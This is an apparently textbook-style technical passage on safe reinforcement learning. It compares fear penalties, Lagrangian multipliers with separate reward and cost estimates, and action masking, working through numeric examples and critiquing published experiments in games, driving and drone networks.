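Lipton and colleagues proposed intrinsic fear, a method that trains a second network to recognise states that tend to come shortly before a catastrophe and subtracts that network's output from the Q-learning target. The network's only safety labels come from past catastrophes.

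When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last few states into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. The number of states that count as dangerous is called the fear radius. With a radius of 5, a crash at step 100 adds roughly the last five states to the danger buffer. The danger buffer keeps every state it receives, which is practical because catastrophes are rare.

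The second network, called the fear model, trains on batches drawn half from each buffer, with the label 1 for danger and 0 for safety. Its output F(s) lies between 0 and 1. The Q-learning target becomes

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λ F(s′)

where λ, the fear factor, sets the strength of the penalty. (The paper's own formula leaves out γ.) In the earlier lane-change example, the ordinary target for moving left was 8.2. If the fear model scores the new position at 0.3 and λ = 5, the target falls to 6.7. The penalty arrives before any crash, and Q-learning passes it back to still earlier actions.

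Lipton and colleagues describe F as the probability of imminent catastrophe, but sampling equally from the two buffers inflates it. Suppose 1% of the states an agent visits are danger states. Equal sampling then multiplies the odds of danger by 99, so a state that precedes a catastrophe on one visit in a hundred gets a score of about 0.5. The fear factor therefore can't be read as the penalty for a crash, as P could.

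The fear factor rises from 0 to its full value over a set number of steps. Lipton's group found that this made training more stable when the factor was large. It also limits the harm from the fear model's uninformative scores early in training.

The radius matters because a warning is useful only if the agent still has time to react. Cart-Pole is a standard test in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Some early Cart-Pole runs with a short radius went badly, and in those runs the fear model gave warnings only in the last five moves, when the pole was already certain to fall. In successful runs, the model often gave intermediate scores of 0.1 to 0.5, which may have helped the agent tell mild danger from certain failure.

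### How much reward fear can cost

A penalty for being near danger could make the agent give up useful behaviour. Lipton and colleagues bound the resulting loss of reward when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If an optimal policy for the original task visits the danger zone with probability at most ε, and the fear model is accurate, the best policy under the fear penalty earns an average reward at most λε below the optimum.

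The proof starts with the original optimal policy, whose score the penalty lowers by at most λε on average. The best policy for the penalised problem must have a penalised score at least as high as the original policy's. Since the penalty can only lower a score, the best penalised policy's task reward is at least as high as its penalised score, and is therefore within λε of the optimum.

With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.005 per step, which is negligible. With λ = 40 and the same ε, it is 0.4, and at ε = 0.03 it is 1.2, which exceeds the highest possible reward, so the bound rules out nothing. The bound's usefulness depends mainly on the assumption that good policies rarely enter danger zones. This is reasonable for a robot that can stay well away from a cliff, but less so for a car in heavy traffic, where almost every useful position is within a few seconds of a possible crash. A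 larger radius gives earlier warnings but enlarges the danger zone, so it can raise ε.

A second theorem shows that the reward lost to errors in the fear model shrinks as the model gets more training examples. Neither theorem bounds the number of catastrophes.

### Results in games

Lipton and colleagues designed the game Adventure Seeker to provoke forgetting. The player moves along a line from 0 to 1, on a hill that rises to the right. Each move shifts the player 0.01 left or right, plus some noise. The reward equals the player's position, but falling off either end is a catastrophe. A good policy moves left above some threshold and right below it. The DQN learned to avoid falling early in training, but with further training it began always moving right. With a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, phased in over 1,000 steps, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs.

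In Cart-Pole, the ordinary DQN eventually failed at a constant rate, and intrinsic fear with a radius of 20 did far better. Lipton's group also tried sampling catastrophic states more often when training an ordinary DQN, but this did not help. This suggests that the agent needed a warning signal in the states before a catastrophe as well as more training on the catastrophe itself.

The experiments on the three Atari games used a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5, and counted each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear raised the reward and reduced the number of lives lost. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road and scores only on reaching the other side. The ordinary DQN never scored within the few thousand episodes allowed, but the agent with intrinsic fear improved quickly. The fear penalty gave this agent a learning signal before its first successful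 crossing, so the improvement is partly due to faster exploration.

In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, the reward rose but the rate of catastrophes stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a strategy that made trading lives for points worthwhile. Like the robot's crash penalty, the fear factor will not stop the agent from taking a risk if the reward is high enough.

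### Learning from rejected actions

Some systems block dangerous actions themselves. A robot's motor controller may refuse a command that would overheat the motor, for example. The agent then stays safe but may learn very little from the refusal. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, trace the problem to the Q-learning target. A rejected action brings no reward and leaves the agent in the same state, so its target is

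0 + γ max Q(s, a′)

Suppose three valid actions have values of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and γ = 0.99. The target for the rejected action is 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891, which is higher than the values of two of the valid actions. Small errors in the network could easily rank it first.

Seurin and colleagues add a second training loss that pushes the value of a rejected action a⁻ below the value of every valid action by a margin m. The loss measures

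Q(s, a⁻) − min [ Q(s, a) − m ]

where the minimum is over the valid actions. With m = 0.1, the rejected action in the example should fall to 0.50 or less. This borrows from methods that learn from demonstrations by pushing an expert's actions above the alternatives. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for each violation, although the margin has to suit the scale of the Q-values.

The agent rarely has information about which other actions are valid in a given state, so a separate classifier predicts this. The classifier learns from whether the environment accepts or rejects each action the agent tries. The extra loss discourages only actions that the environment has rejected, which limits the damage from an inaccurate classifier early in training.

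The first test was a maze in which each room's colour determined which 3 of 15 actions worked. An ordinary DQN reached the exit only 20% of the time, often because it had learned the right actions for one room and kept trying them in others. With the extra loss, the agent tried fewer forbidden actions and found near-optimal policies. The second test was a text game with 46 commands, which DQN solved about half the time. The extra loss again reduced invalid actions and sped up learning.

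Most of the rejected actions in these tests were merely useless, such as trying to take a sword that wasn't there, and the environment stopped each rejected action before it could have any effect. The results therefore show that the agent learns faster under a reliable guard, but they don't measure how safely it would act without one. An action that the guard allows gets no extra loss, even if it leads to a crash ten steps later.

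### Learned penalties since 2025

Intrinsic fear needs catastrophes to learn from. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to teach fear from a few examples instead. Their agent walks in a simulated street where stepping into danger ends the episode without any negative reward. Before training, the researchers show a memory network 38 short sequences of approaching danger and 38 safe ones. During training, the agent receives a penalty when the similarity between its recent behaviour and the dangerous sequences passes a threshold. The agent learns with PPO rather than Q-learning, but the penalty works in the same way as in intrinsic fear.

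Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes of at most 150 steps, and the results are averages over five runs:

| Method | Mean episode length | Mean task reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without fear | 115 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 |

With the two lower thresholds, agents lasted 12% to 18% longer than agents trained with PPO alone. At a threshold of 0.95, the penalty applied only to close copies of the dangerous examples, and episodes were shorter than without the fear penalty. Sanchez and colleagues describe the agent as able to solve the environment, but its mean reward never exceeded 0.001, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that relied on a known optimal policy. These results are better evidence that the method helps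 agents avoid danger than that it helps them complete the task safely.

The earlier version of the penalty, which compared single images, did the most harm. It gave a small negative reward at all times, so the agent got the most reward by ending the episode as soon as possible, even by walking into danger. A learned penalty can cause the unsafe behaviour it is meant to prevent if it never drops to zero in safe states.

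In *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Lian and Zhang (2025) delayed the collision penalty to keep their robot from becoming too cautious. The robot searches simulated rooms for an object, using six actions such as moving forward or turning. For the first million episodes, it explores without the penalty while a separate network learns to predict whether moving forward will cause a collision. For the next two million, the robot receives that prediction as an input, and each collision reduces its reward by 0.5.

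For one navigation model, this raised the share of searches that succeeded without a collision from 60.0% to 65.3%. A plain penalty applied from the start raised it only to 61.2%, but that penalty was 0.1, a fifth of the size. Some or all of the difference may therefore come from the stronger penalty rather than the prediction and the delay. Wang and colleagues also trained with A3C, which learns a policy directly, so it isn't clear how much of the gain would carry over to a DQN.

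Driving research has also returned to fear penalties. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a learned fear signal as a soft penalty that steers the agent away from actions likely to have dangerous or highly uncertain outcomes. It sets the size of its penalty for violations by assuming that the car will crash within a fixed number of steps after entering an unsafe course, much like the assumption behind the formula for K.

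*Brain-SAD* (2026) criticises an earlier driving method, FNI-RL, for calculating fear from the current state alone. Two cars in the same state get the same fear score even if one is about to brake and the other to accelerate. Subtracting the same amount from the value of every action doesn't change how the actions rank, so such a score can't help the agent choose. Lipton's penalty avoids this problem by scoring the state that follows the action.

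## Weighing a separate safety value against the task value

A crash penalty leaves the agent with one number per action, in which progress and danger are already mixed. A score of 4.8 could belong to a slow, safe move or to a fast one with a real chance of a crash. The agent can instead learn Q_r and Q_c as separate estimates and combine them only when it chooses, by taking the action with the highest

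Q_r(s, a) − λ Q_c(s, a)

The multiplier λ does the same job as the penalty, but the algorithm adjusts it during training. It raises λ while the agent's average cost exceeds the budget and lowers λ when the cost is below it. For the car in the middle lane, the scores at two values of λ are:

| Action | Q_r | Q_c | Score at λ = 20 | Score at λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 6 | 0.01 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
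| Move left | 8 | 0.08 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Move right | 3 | 0.02 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The car moves left at λ = 20 and keeps its lane at λ = 40.

### The procedure

The replay buffer stores the reward and the cost of each step as separate numbers. For each stored step, the algorithm finds the action a* that the agent would now take in the next state, which is the one with the highest Q_r(s′, a′) − λ Q_c(s′, a′). Both targets use this action:

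target for Q_r: r + γ Q_r(s′, a*)

target for Q_c: c + γ Q_c(s′, a*)

If the episode ends at s′, the targets are just r and c. At longer intervals the algorithm updates the multiplier:

λ ← max{ 0, λ + η (C − d) }

Here C is the average cost per episode since the last update, d is the budget and η is a step size. C should come from measured costs rather than from Q_c. If Q_c were too low, the agent would underestimate the cost of its actions, and a multiplier updated from the same estimate might not increase when the actual cost exceeded the budget.

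The two targets need to use the same next action because otherwise they estimate the results of different choices. Suppose the car moves out of the right-hand lane with a reward of 1 and no cost. As before, rewards are discounted by γ = 0.9 and crash probabilities are not discounted. With λ = 40, the car would keep its lane next, so the task target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 and the safety target is 0.01. If each target used its own best action, the task target would rise to 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, while the safety target would still be 0.01. The move would then get credit for both the reward of going left again and the safety of keeping the lane, though no single next action offers both.

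When rewards and costs have the same discount factor, subtracting λ times the safety target from the task target gives

(r − λc) + γ max [ Q_r(s′, a′) − λ Q_c(s′, a′) ]

This is the ordinary Q-learning target for the reward r − λc. With a fixed λ and a lookup table, the agent therefore ends up with the same scores as one trained with a penalty of λ.

The multiplier has to change more slowly than the Q-values, because C is useful only if it describes the policy that the current λ produces. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) note in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that convergence proofs for these methods rely on this difference in speed to treat λ as constant while the policy learns. If λ moves too fast, it keeps rising after it is high enough, and the agent becomes too cautious. Each update to λ also needs enough episodes. A robot on the fast route, which has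 a crash probability of 0.10, completes 20 trips without a crash about 12% of the time. An update based on those crash-free trips would lower λ even though the robot was taking twice the permitted risk.

### What separation gains

Separate estimates help when λ changes. Suppose the penalty rises from 40 to 80 for a robot with a single Q-value. Its estimate for the fast route must fall from 6 to 2, and with a learning rate of 0.1 it takes seven more fast trips to drop below the slow route's 4, ignoring noise from individual crashes. A robot with separate estimates changes route on the next trip.

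Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022) explain in *How to Learn from Risk* that a replay buffer makes the single estimate worse. If the buffer stores mixed rewards, those rewards have the wrong weighting after every change in λ. Storing r and c separately and mixing them during training fixes the data, but the network's existing estimates are still wrong after each change.

Even with separate values, the agent has some relearning to do in a problem with many steps, because a new λ changes what it does later and it has to update both values to match. But the scales of the values don't change. A crash probability, for example, stays between 0 and 1 whatever the value of λ, whereas a value that combines both objectives can change by hundreds.

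Separate estimates are also easier to check. An engineer can compare Q_c with the crash record, or see that a move has an estimated 8% chance of ending in a crash, but can do neither with a mixed score of 4.8.

### An early weighted method

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, learned a separate risk value well before deep Q-networks. They defined risk as the probability of entering an error state, such as a dangerous pressure in a chemical plant, and learned it from an undiscounted cost of 1 for reaching such a state. They argued against using a large negative reward because the designer then can't tell how likely an error is.

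Their agent maximises ξQ_r − Q_c, which ranks actions the same way as Q_r − λQ_c with λ = 1/ξ. The algorithm raises ξ, giving the task more weight, until the risk passes a chosen threshold. The risk is undiscounted, so when the reward is discounted, the combined score doesn't correspond to any single penalised reward.

The main test was a tank with random inflows that feeds a distillation column. The controller had to keep the outflow close to a set value and keep the tank's level and concentrations within limits with a chosen probability. An earlier optimisation method had solved the problem for linear dynamics and Gaussian inflows. Geibel and Wysotzki's method needed neither assumption, but they could not guarantee that it would converge for continuous states.

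They were looking for good deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. In the three-route example, a weighted search for such a policy would miss the middle route, just as a fixed penalty does. As ξ rises past 1/60, the best route changes directly from slow to fast and the risk jumps from 0 to 0.10, so a search with a risk threshold of 0.05 ends with the slow route.

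### The multiplier cycles around 60

An automatic multiplier has the same difficulty. Suppose η = 20, λ starts at 0.5, and each update uses enough trips for C to equal the route's true crash probability. The robot begins on the fast route, and each update adds 20 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 1 to λ. After 60 updates λ is 60.5, just above the threshold of 60, and the robot switches to the slow route. The next update subtracts 1, so λ returns to 59.5 and the robot goes back to the fast route. The robot alternates between the two routes from then on.

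A smaller η makes λ swing less, but the policy still switches between crash probabilities of 0 and 0.10, however close λ stays to 60.

Averaged over a cycle, the robot's results match those of the earlier coin toss between the two routes, with a reward of 7 and a crash probability of 0.05. Smoothed training curves would therefore look good. But once training stops, the robot either takes the fast route every time, at twice the permitted risk, or takes the slow route every time and earns 4.

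The flips also disturb Q_r and Q_c for decisions before the choice of route. Depending on which route scores higher at that moment, the update passes back either a value of 10 with a risk of 0.10 or a value of 4 with a risk of 0. At λ = 60 both give a combined score of 4, so the score stays steady while the risk estimate jumps. Near such a tie, an estimate of Q_c can be badly out of date a few updates later.

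If the robot takes the fast route on a fraction p of its trips and the slow route on the rest, it earns 4 + 6p on average, with a crash probability of 0.10p. For a crash budget d of up to 0.10, it can use the full budget by setting p = 10d. It then earns 4 + 60d, which is 60d more than it would earn by always taking the slow route.

| Budget | Best single route | Reward | Share of fast trips in the best mixture | Reward |
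|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Slow | 4 | 20% | 5.2 |
| 0.05 | Middle | 6 | 50% | 7.0 |
| 0.08 | Middle | 6 | 80% | 8.8 |
| 0.10 | Fast | 10 | 100% | 10.0 |

The 60 in the formula is the multiplier. It measures how much reward is given up for safety in this problem, since each extra 0.01 of permitted crash probability allows 0.6 more reward.

### Why a zero duality gap doesn't help a greedy agent

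The theory behind multipliers seems at first to rule this failure out. For each λ, consider the best score that any policy can reach when going over budget costs λ per unit and staying under it earns λ per unit:

D(λ) = max { expected reward − λ (expected cost − d) }

A policy within the budget never loses anything from the second term, so D(λ) is at least as high as the reward of the best such policy. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible. The duality gap is the difference between that lowest bound and the best reward actually available within the budget. For the three routes with d = 0.05, the scores are:

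| λ | Slow | Middle | Fast | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 60 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 80 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The lowest bound is 7, at λ = 60. An even mixture of slow and fast earns 7, so the gap is zero if the robot may randomise. If it must always take the same route, it can earn at most 6, so the gap is 1.

Paternain and colleagues proved that constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap when rewards and costs are bounded, at least one policy stays strictly within every limit, and the set of policies includes randomised ones.

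The proof describes each policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time the agent spends on each state-action pair. Expected reward and cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any mixture of two policies' occupation measures, some policy, possibly randomised, has that mixture as its own. Its reward and cost are therefore the same mixture of the two policies' rewards and costs. This means the plot of best reward against budget never falls below a straight line joining two of its points. For the three routes with randomisation, the plot is the line 4 + 60d. Without randomisation, the argument fails and the plot is a staircase with steps at 4, 6 and 10.

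Even when randomised policies are allowed, the theorem gives the right λ and the right reward but not which policy to use. At λ = 60, the slow route, the fast route and every mixture of them have the same score, so an agent that takes the highest-scoring action will pick slow or fast according to tiny errors in its estimates. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ties should be common. For any fixed λ, some deterministic policy is among the best, but the constrained problem often needs a randomised policy. When it does, the randomised policy must tie with a deterministic one at the correct λ.

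Neural networks add a further error. Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by an amount proportional to how badly the network can misrepresent a policy, and conclude that the loss is almost zero for a flexible network. The bound is useful only if the network can represent randomised policies, which a greedy DQN can't do. Where the policy should choose evenly between two actions, the DQN gives one of them probability 1, so its error is large no matter how many weights it has.

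The experiment was a weak test of this point. An agent in a grid world had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. With exact optimisation at each step, the gap effectively vanished. With a single approximate learning step, it shrank more slowly and settled near zero. The agent learned to use the safe bridge, but always doing so was already close to the best mixture because the budget allowed only 1% of crossings on the unsafe one.

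A zero duality gap also depends on the agent facing one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie within a range and the policy must meet its limit in the worst case. The gap in this example is positive, but it falls to zero when the range shrinks to a single value.

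### Using a mixture on purpose

One remedy is to save copies of the networks during training and draw one at random at the start of each episode. In theory, a policy averaged over enough of the training run has the same long-run reward and cost as the run itself. Storing every copy is impractical, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out. With a single budget, though, two well-chosen policies are enough. If measured costs are 0 for the slow policy and 0.10 for the fast one, the fast policy should get a share of

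(0.05 − 0) / (0.10 − 0) = 0.5

The draw should normally happen once per episode, because a car that chooses at random at every step whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right may drive into it.

Another remedy is to choose actions at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their scores. At λ = 60 the three routes score 4, 3 and 4, so the robot takes the slow and fast routes on 42% of trips each and the middle route on 16%. It earns about 6.84 with a crash probability of 0.05. A small change in λ now changes these shares slightly instead of switching the robot to a different route, so λ can settle. The targets for Q_r and Q_c have to average over the next actions with the same probabilities. But the agent also randomises where it shouldn't. In the middle lane at λ = 60, keeping the lane scores 5.4 and moving left 3.2, but the car would still move left about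 10% of the time, at a crash risk of 0.08.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the flips between behaviours. They treat the multiplier λ as part of the state, so the agent learns what to do for every combination of state and λ. During training, the algorithm samples many values of λ but doesn't update them. After training, the agent measures its costs and updates λ as it runs, which switches it between the behaviours it has learned. With Q-learning, the networks would take λ as an extra input.

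The multiplier λ then reflects past violations. For the robot with one update per trip, a crash adds 0.95η to λ, and each trip without a crash subtracts 0.05η, so λ returns to its earlier value after 19 trips without a crash. In the long run, the robot splits its trips evenly between the fast and slow routes.

In their small example, an agent moves between three places. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of two monitoring sites and as much time as possible at a base between them. The best policy is to choose each move by a fair coin toss. A weighted reward leads the agent either to return to the base as often as it can or to stay at one site forever, except when both multipliers are exactly 1, where every policy has the same score. When the state included λ, no stretch of ten steps met the target for the first site, but the average over the run was exactly a third. When the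 policy had to be relearned as λ changed, it took about 8,000 more stretches to respond after λ crossed the threshold, and λ overshot in the meantime.

In a larger test, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a continuous area. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

According to the accompanying theorem, the agent meets its limits in the long run with probability 1 and earns within ηB²/2 of the best average reward, where B is the largest possible gap between a measured cost and its limit. The robot has B = 0.95, so η = 0.2 puts it within about 0.09 of the best reward. But the method starts with λ = 0 after training, and λ rises by only 0.01 per fast trip on average. Reaching 60 takes about 6,000 trips, with about 600 crashes, twice the number the budget allows. These extra crashes have a negligible effect on the long-run average,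 so the theorem doesn't rule them out. Starting λ near its expected final value avoids most of them.

Whether a mixture of routes is acceptable depends on what the budget limits. An operator responsible for the total number of crashes can use a mixture. But a passenger who gets the fast route faces a risk of 0.10, whatever happens on other trips. If the risk of each trip must stay within 0.05 once the route is known, the middle route is the best choice, and no value of the multiplier will lead to it.

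### SafeDQN in simulated traffic

Schmidt and colleagues built SafeDQN, which applies the multiplier method to driving. (Girstl and colleagues' baseline of the same name puts λc into the reward instead.) The car can switch lanes, choose one of several target speeds or carry on as it is. It receives a reward for speed at each step, 100 for reaching its destination and −100 for crashing or leaving its route. A crash also adds a separate cost of 1. SafeDQN trains for 2 million steps and updates λ every 2,000.

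By default, SafeDQN chooses the next action separately for each target, so Q_r is based on the best later actions for the task and Q_c on the safest ones. Schmidt's group also tested a version that uses the same next action for both targets. The table gives the mean return and crash rate over four training runs. PPO learns a policy directly, and RCPO+ is a related method that adds a multiplier and separate estimates of reward and cost.

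| Scenario | DQN | PPO | RCPO+ | SafeDQN | SafeDQN, shared action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 78 / 0% | 141 / 8% | 149 / 4% | 150 / 0% | 158 / 0% |
| Right turn | 74 / 30% | 111 / 10% | 71 / 4% | 156 / 0% | 151 / 0% |
| Roundabout | 42 / 4% | 118 / 18% | 66 / 6% | 44 / 0% | 97 / 0% |
| Highway drive | 14 / 20% | 144 / 20% | 153 / 16% | 107 / 18% | 96 / 38% |
| Highway merge | 4 / 0% | 45 / 2% | 21 / 0% | 5 / 0% | 4 / 0% |
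| Highway split | 40 / 0% | 148 / 6% | 66 / 0% | 132 / 0% | 88 / 1% |

SafeDQN had no crashes in five of the six scenarios, but ordinary DQN also had none in three of those five. The shared action more than doubled the return in the roundabout but also doubled the crash rate on the open highway. Schmidt and colleagues call the shared action's results mixed, though they noticed less oscillation with it.

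The crash rates are also biased low, because the table includes only checkpoints from the safest tenth of each run. Each checkpoint was tested for 100 episodes, while the budget was one crash in 1,000. A policy that crashed once in 200 episodes, five times the budgeted rate, would still have about a 13% chance of completing 400 episodes without a crash, so these tests can't confirm that SafeDQN met its budget.

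The adjustable multiplier's contribution is also unclear. λ started at 100 with a step size of 1. An update without crashes lowers it by 0.001, so it could fall by at most 1 over the 1,000 updates in a run, though it could rise much further. Since the reward already included −100 for a crash, SafeDQN began with a total weight of about 200 on crashes, compared with 100 for DQN. Testing a DQN with a crash penalty of 200 would have shown whether the separate estimates themselves accounted for the difference in results.

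The experiments give better support for readable risk estimates. Schmidt's group used a threshold on Q_c to flag risky actions, then measured recall (the share of actions immediately causing a crash that had been flagged) and precision (the share of flagged actions that immediately caused a crash). Recall ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. Precision was at least 0.88 everywhere except on the open highway, where it was 0.21. SafeDQN also drove worst on the open highway, and the low precision suggests that the risk estimator was partly responsible. However, the test covers only immediate crashes, so a correct warning of a crash two steps ahead counts as a false alarm.

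Schmidt and colleagues offer another explanation for the poor highway results. Random driving does fairly well there, so PPO may benefit from its randomised policy while SafeDQN has to find a good deterministic one.

### An augmented penalty for wireless networks

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use multipliers in a DQN without keeping a separate Q_c. Their method, Safe-Deep Q-Learning, subtracts all the penalties inside one Q-learning target. For a limit that applies at every step, the penalty is

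ν g + (ρ/2) g²

where g is the amount by which the agent exceeds the limit, or 0 if it doesn't. This is an augmented Lagrangian, meaning a multiplier term with a squared term added. With ν = 2 and ρ = 10, exceeding a limit by 0.1 costs 0.25, and exceeding it by 1 costs 7. The algorithm raises ν when violations continue and multiplies ρ by 1.1, up to a maximum.

When the budget d covers a whole episode, the penalty at each step is λ(c − (1 − γ)d). Every step gets the same allowance, (1 − γ)d, which is 5% of the budget at γ = 0.95. The discounted sum of these allowances over an endless run is d.

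The squared term wouldn't help the robot find the middle route. The cost at each step is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and squaring changes neither value, so each crash would carry a fixed penalty of ν + ρ/2. Squaring the excess of the expected cost over the budget could make the middle route optimal, but that quantity isn't a sum of costs at individual steps, so an ordinary Q-learning target can't include it.

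In the main experiment, five drones serve as flying base stations. Each chooses its movements, radio channels and transmission power. The drones must stay 30 metres apart, keep enough battery and deliver safety messages to one another, while sending as much data as possible to the ground. The results below come from 100 test episodes. MAPPO-Lagrangian learns policies directly and also uses multipliers.

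| Measure | DQN without constraints | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Safe-Deep Q-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance violations | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Successful safety broadcasts | 61% | 92% | 100% |
| Data rate to the ground (Mbps) | 65 | 65 | 50 |

A separate safety shield makes a drone hover whenever its chosen move would bring it too close to another, so the absence of distance violations isn't evidence that the multipliers work. In training, the version without the shield also learned to keep its distance, but only after collisions. The broadcasts are a better test of the multipliers because the shield doesn't enforce them, and both versions reached full broadcast reliability in training. The shield also helped the drones learn the task, with a final training data rate of about 55 Mbps, compared with 48 Mbps without it.

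In another experiment, the agent directed signals around rubble after a disaster by adjusting a reflecting surface. An ordinary DQN met the signal requirements in 81% of test episodes and used 6.75 watts. Safe-Deep Q-Learning met them in all 100 episodes but used 9.96 watts, about 48% more.

Peng and colleagues say that their multipliers learn much more slowly than the network, but they list a step size of 0.1 for the multipliers and 0.00002 for the network. These step sizes aren't directly comparable because they apply to different quantities. Any difference in speed must come largely from the schedule, which updates the multipliers once per episode and the network many times per episode.

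Their convergence theorem for long-run budgets guarantees that the sequence of policies keeps returning to ones that meet the budget or come arbitrarily close to it, but not that training settles on such a policy. The robot that alternates between the slow and fast routes satisfies this guarantee, even though every second policy in its cycle carries twice the permitted risk.

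## Removing unsafe actions from the choice and from the learning target

Penalties and multipliers both weigh danger against task value, and no weight makes the robot choose the middle route. A mask instead removes every action that fails a safety test, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest task value. With a limit of 0.05 on the crash probability, the mask removes the fast route, and the robot chooses the middle route, worth 6, over the slow one, worth 4.

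The robot makes only one decision, so masking unsafe actions when it chooses is enough. An agent that makes a series of decisions also has to learn the value of its earlier actions given that the mask will remove some later ones.

### Masking only when the agent acts

The simplest design trains ordinary Q-learning and applies the mask only when the agent acts. Kalweit and colleagues call this Safe Policy Extraction, and they give a small example in which it chooses badly. The agent first picks one of two paths. The lower path is safe and ends with a return of 2. The upper path leads to a second fork, where one branch passes through an unsafe state and ends with 3, while the other is safe and ends with 1. Ignoring discounting, the three methods give these results:

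| Method | Value of upper path | Value of lower path | Path taken | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 3 | 2 | Upper, unsafe branch | 3 |
| Mask only when acting | 3 | 2 | Upper, safe branch | 1 |
| Constrained update | 1 | 2 | Lower | 2 |

Ordinary Q-learning values the upper path at 3 because it assumes the agent will take the unsafe branch. An agent with a late mask therefore goes up, can't take that branch at the second fork, and ends with 1. More training doesn't help, since 3 is the correct value for an agent without a mask.

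### The constrained update

The constrained update applies the mask inside the learning target as well. If S(s′) is the safe action set in the next state, the target is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with a′ in S(s′)

At the second fork, only the branch worth 1 is in the set, so the upper path gets a value of 1 and the agent takes the lower path. In a DQN, the algorithm applies the safety rules to the next state of each transition it draws from the replay buffer and computes the learning target from only the actions that pass. It applies the same rules to the current state when the agent acts. It also moves the target network slightly towards the current network at every update instead of replacing it at intervals.

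The buffer can contain unsafe actions. The network learns values for them, but no target uses those values, so the agent can learn from records of reckless driving without its value estimates assuming that it will drive recklessly in the future.

If the rules fix the safe action set of each state in advance and always leave at least one action, the constrained update is ordinary Q-learning on a problem with fewer actions. Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof then applies, and it requires unlimited trials of only the permitted actions. If the rules are correct, the agent can learn the right values without repeatedly crashing.

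### When the safe action set depends on the policy

Some limits cover several steps. In the lane-changing study by Kalweit and colleagues, a comfort rule allows at most two lane changes in ten seconds, so whether a lane change is acceptable now depends on how many the car will make next. The algorithm predicts the undiscounted count of lane changes over H steps, assuming the car will take the highest-valued action in the safe action set at each later step. The definitions are therefore circular, because the policy determines the count, the count determines the safe action set, and the safe action set determines the policy.

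The paper includes a theorem that constrained policy iteration still converges to the best deterministic policy. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it in every state. In the constrained version, each improvement uses only actions that would keep the agent within the limits if it followed its current policy afterwards.

A two-step example contradicts the theorem. In it, a car may change lanes at most once in two steps. Changing lanes at the first step gives a reward of 3, changing at the second gives 1, and staying in the lane gives 0.

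| Policy | First step | Second step | Lane changes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Keep | Keep | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 iteration | Change | Change | 2 | 4 |
| After 2 iterations | Keep | Change | 1 | 1 |
| After 3 or more | Keep | Change | 1 | 1 |
| Best permitted | Change | Keep | 1 | 3 |

In the first iteration, a lane change at either step looks acceptable because the starting policy makes no other lane changes. The improved policy therefore changes lanes at both steps and breaks the limit. In the second iteration, the lane change at the first step fails the test because the current policy also changes lanes at the second step. The lane change at the second step passes because no later step remains. The policy stays the same after this iteration.

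The proof assumes that the old and new policies have the same safe action set. That assumption holds when the rules fix the set in advance, but here the set changes with the policy. In the example, the reward falls from 4 to 1, which contradicts the proof's conclusion that it never falls.

Adding the number of recent lane changes to the state solves this example. After one change, the state shows that another would break the limit, so the safe action set no longer depends on the policy. The ordinary constrained update then finds the policy worth 3. This works for events the agent can count as they happen, but not for a limit on the risk of a future crash.

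### Tree problems and lane changes

Kalweit and colleagues first tested the constrained update on larger versions of the two-path example, with up to ten extra branches. Nearly all the high-return paths led through unsafe states. They compared the update with Q-learning that used a reward of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. The constrained update needed 25% fewer samples than Q-learning to find the best policy with one branch, and up to 90% fewer with ten.

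These savings don't account for the work of obtaining the safety information. The penalised agent had to enter an unsafe state to learn that it was unsafe, while the constrained agent had the list from the start. The experiment measures how much time an agent saves by knowing the rules, which grows with the number of unsafe branches. It doesn't show that the method needs fewer samples to learn which states are unsafe.

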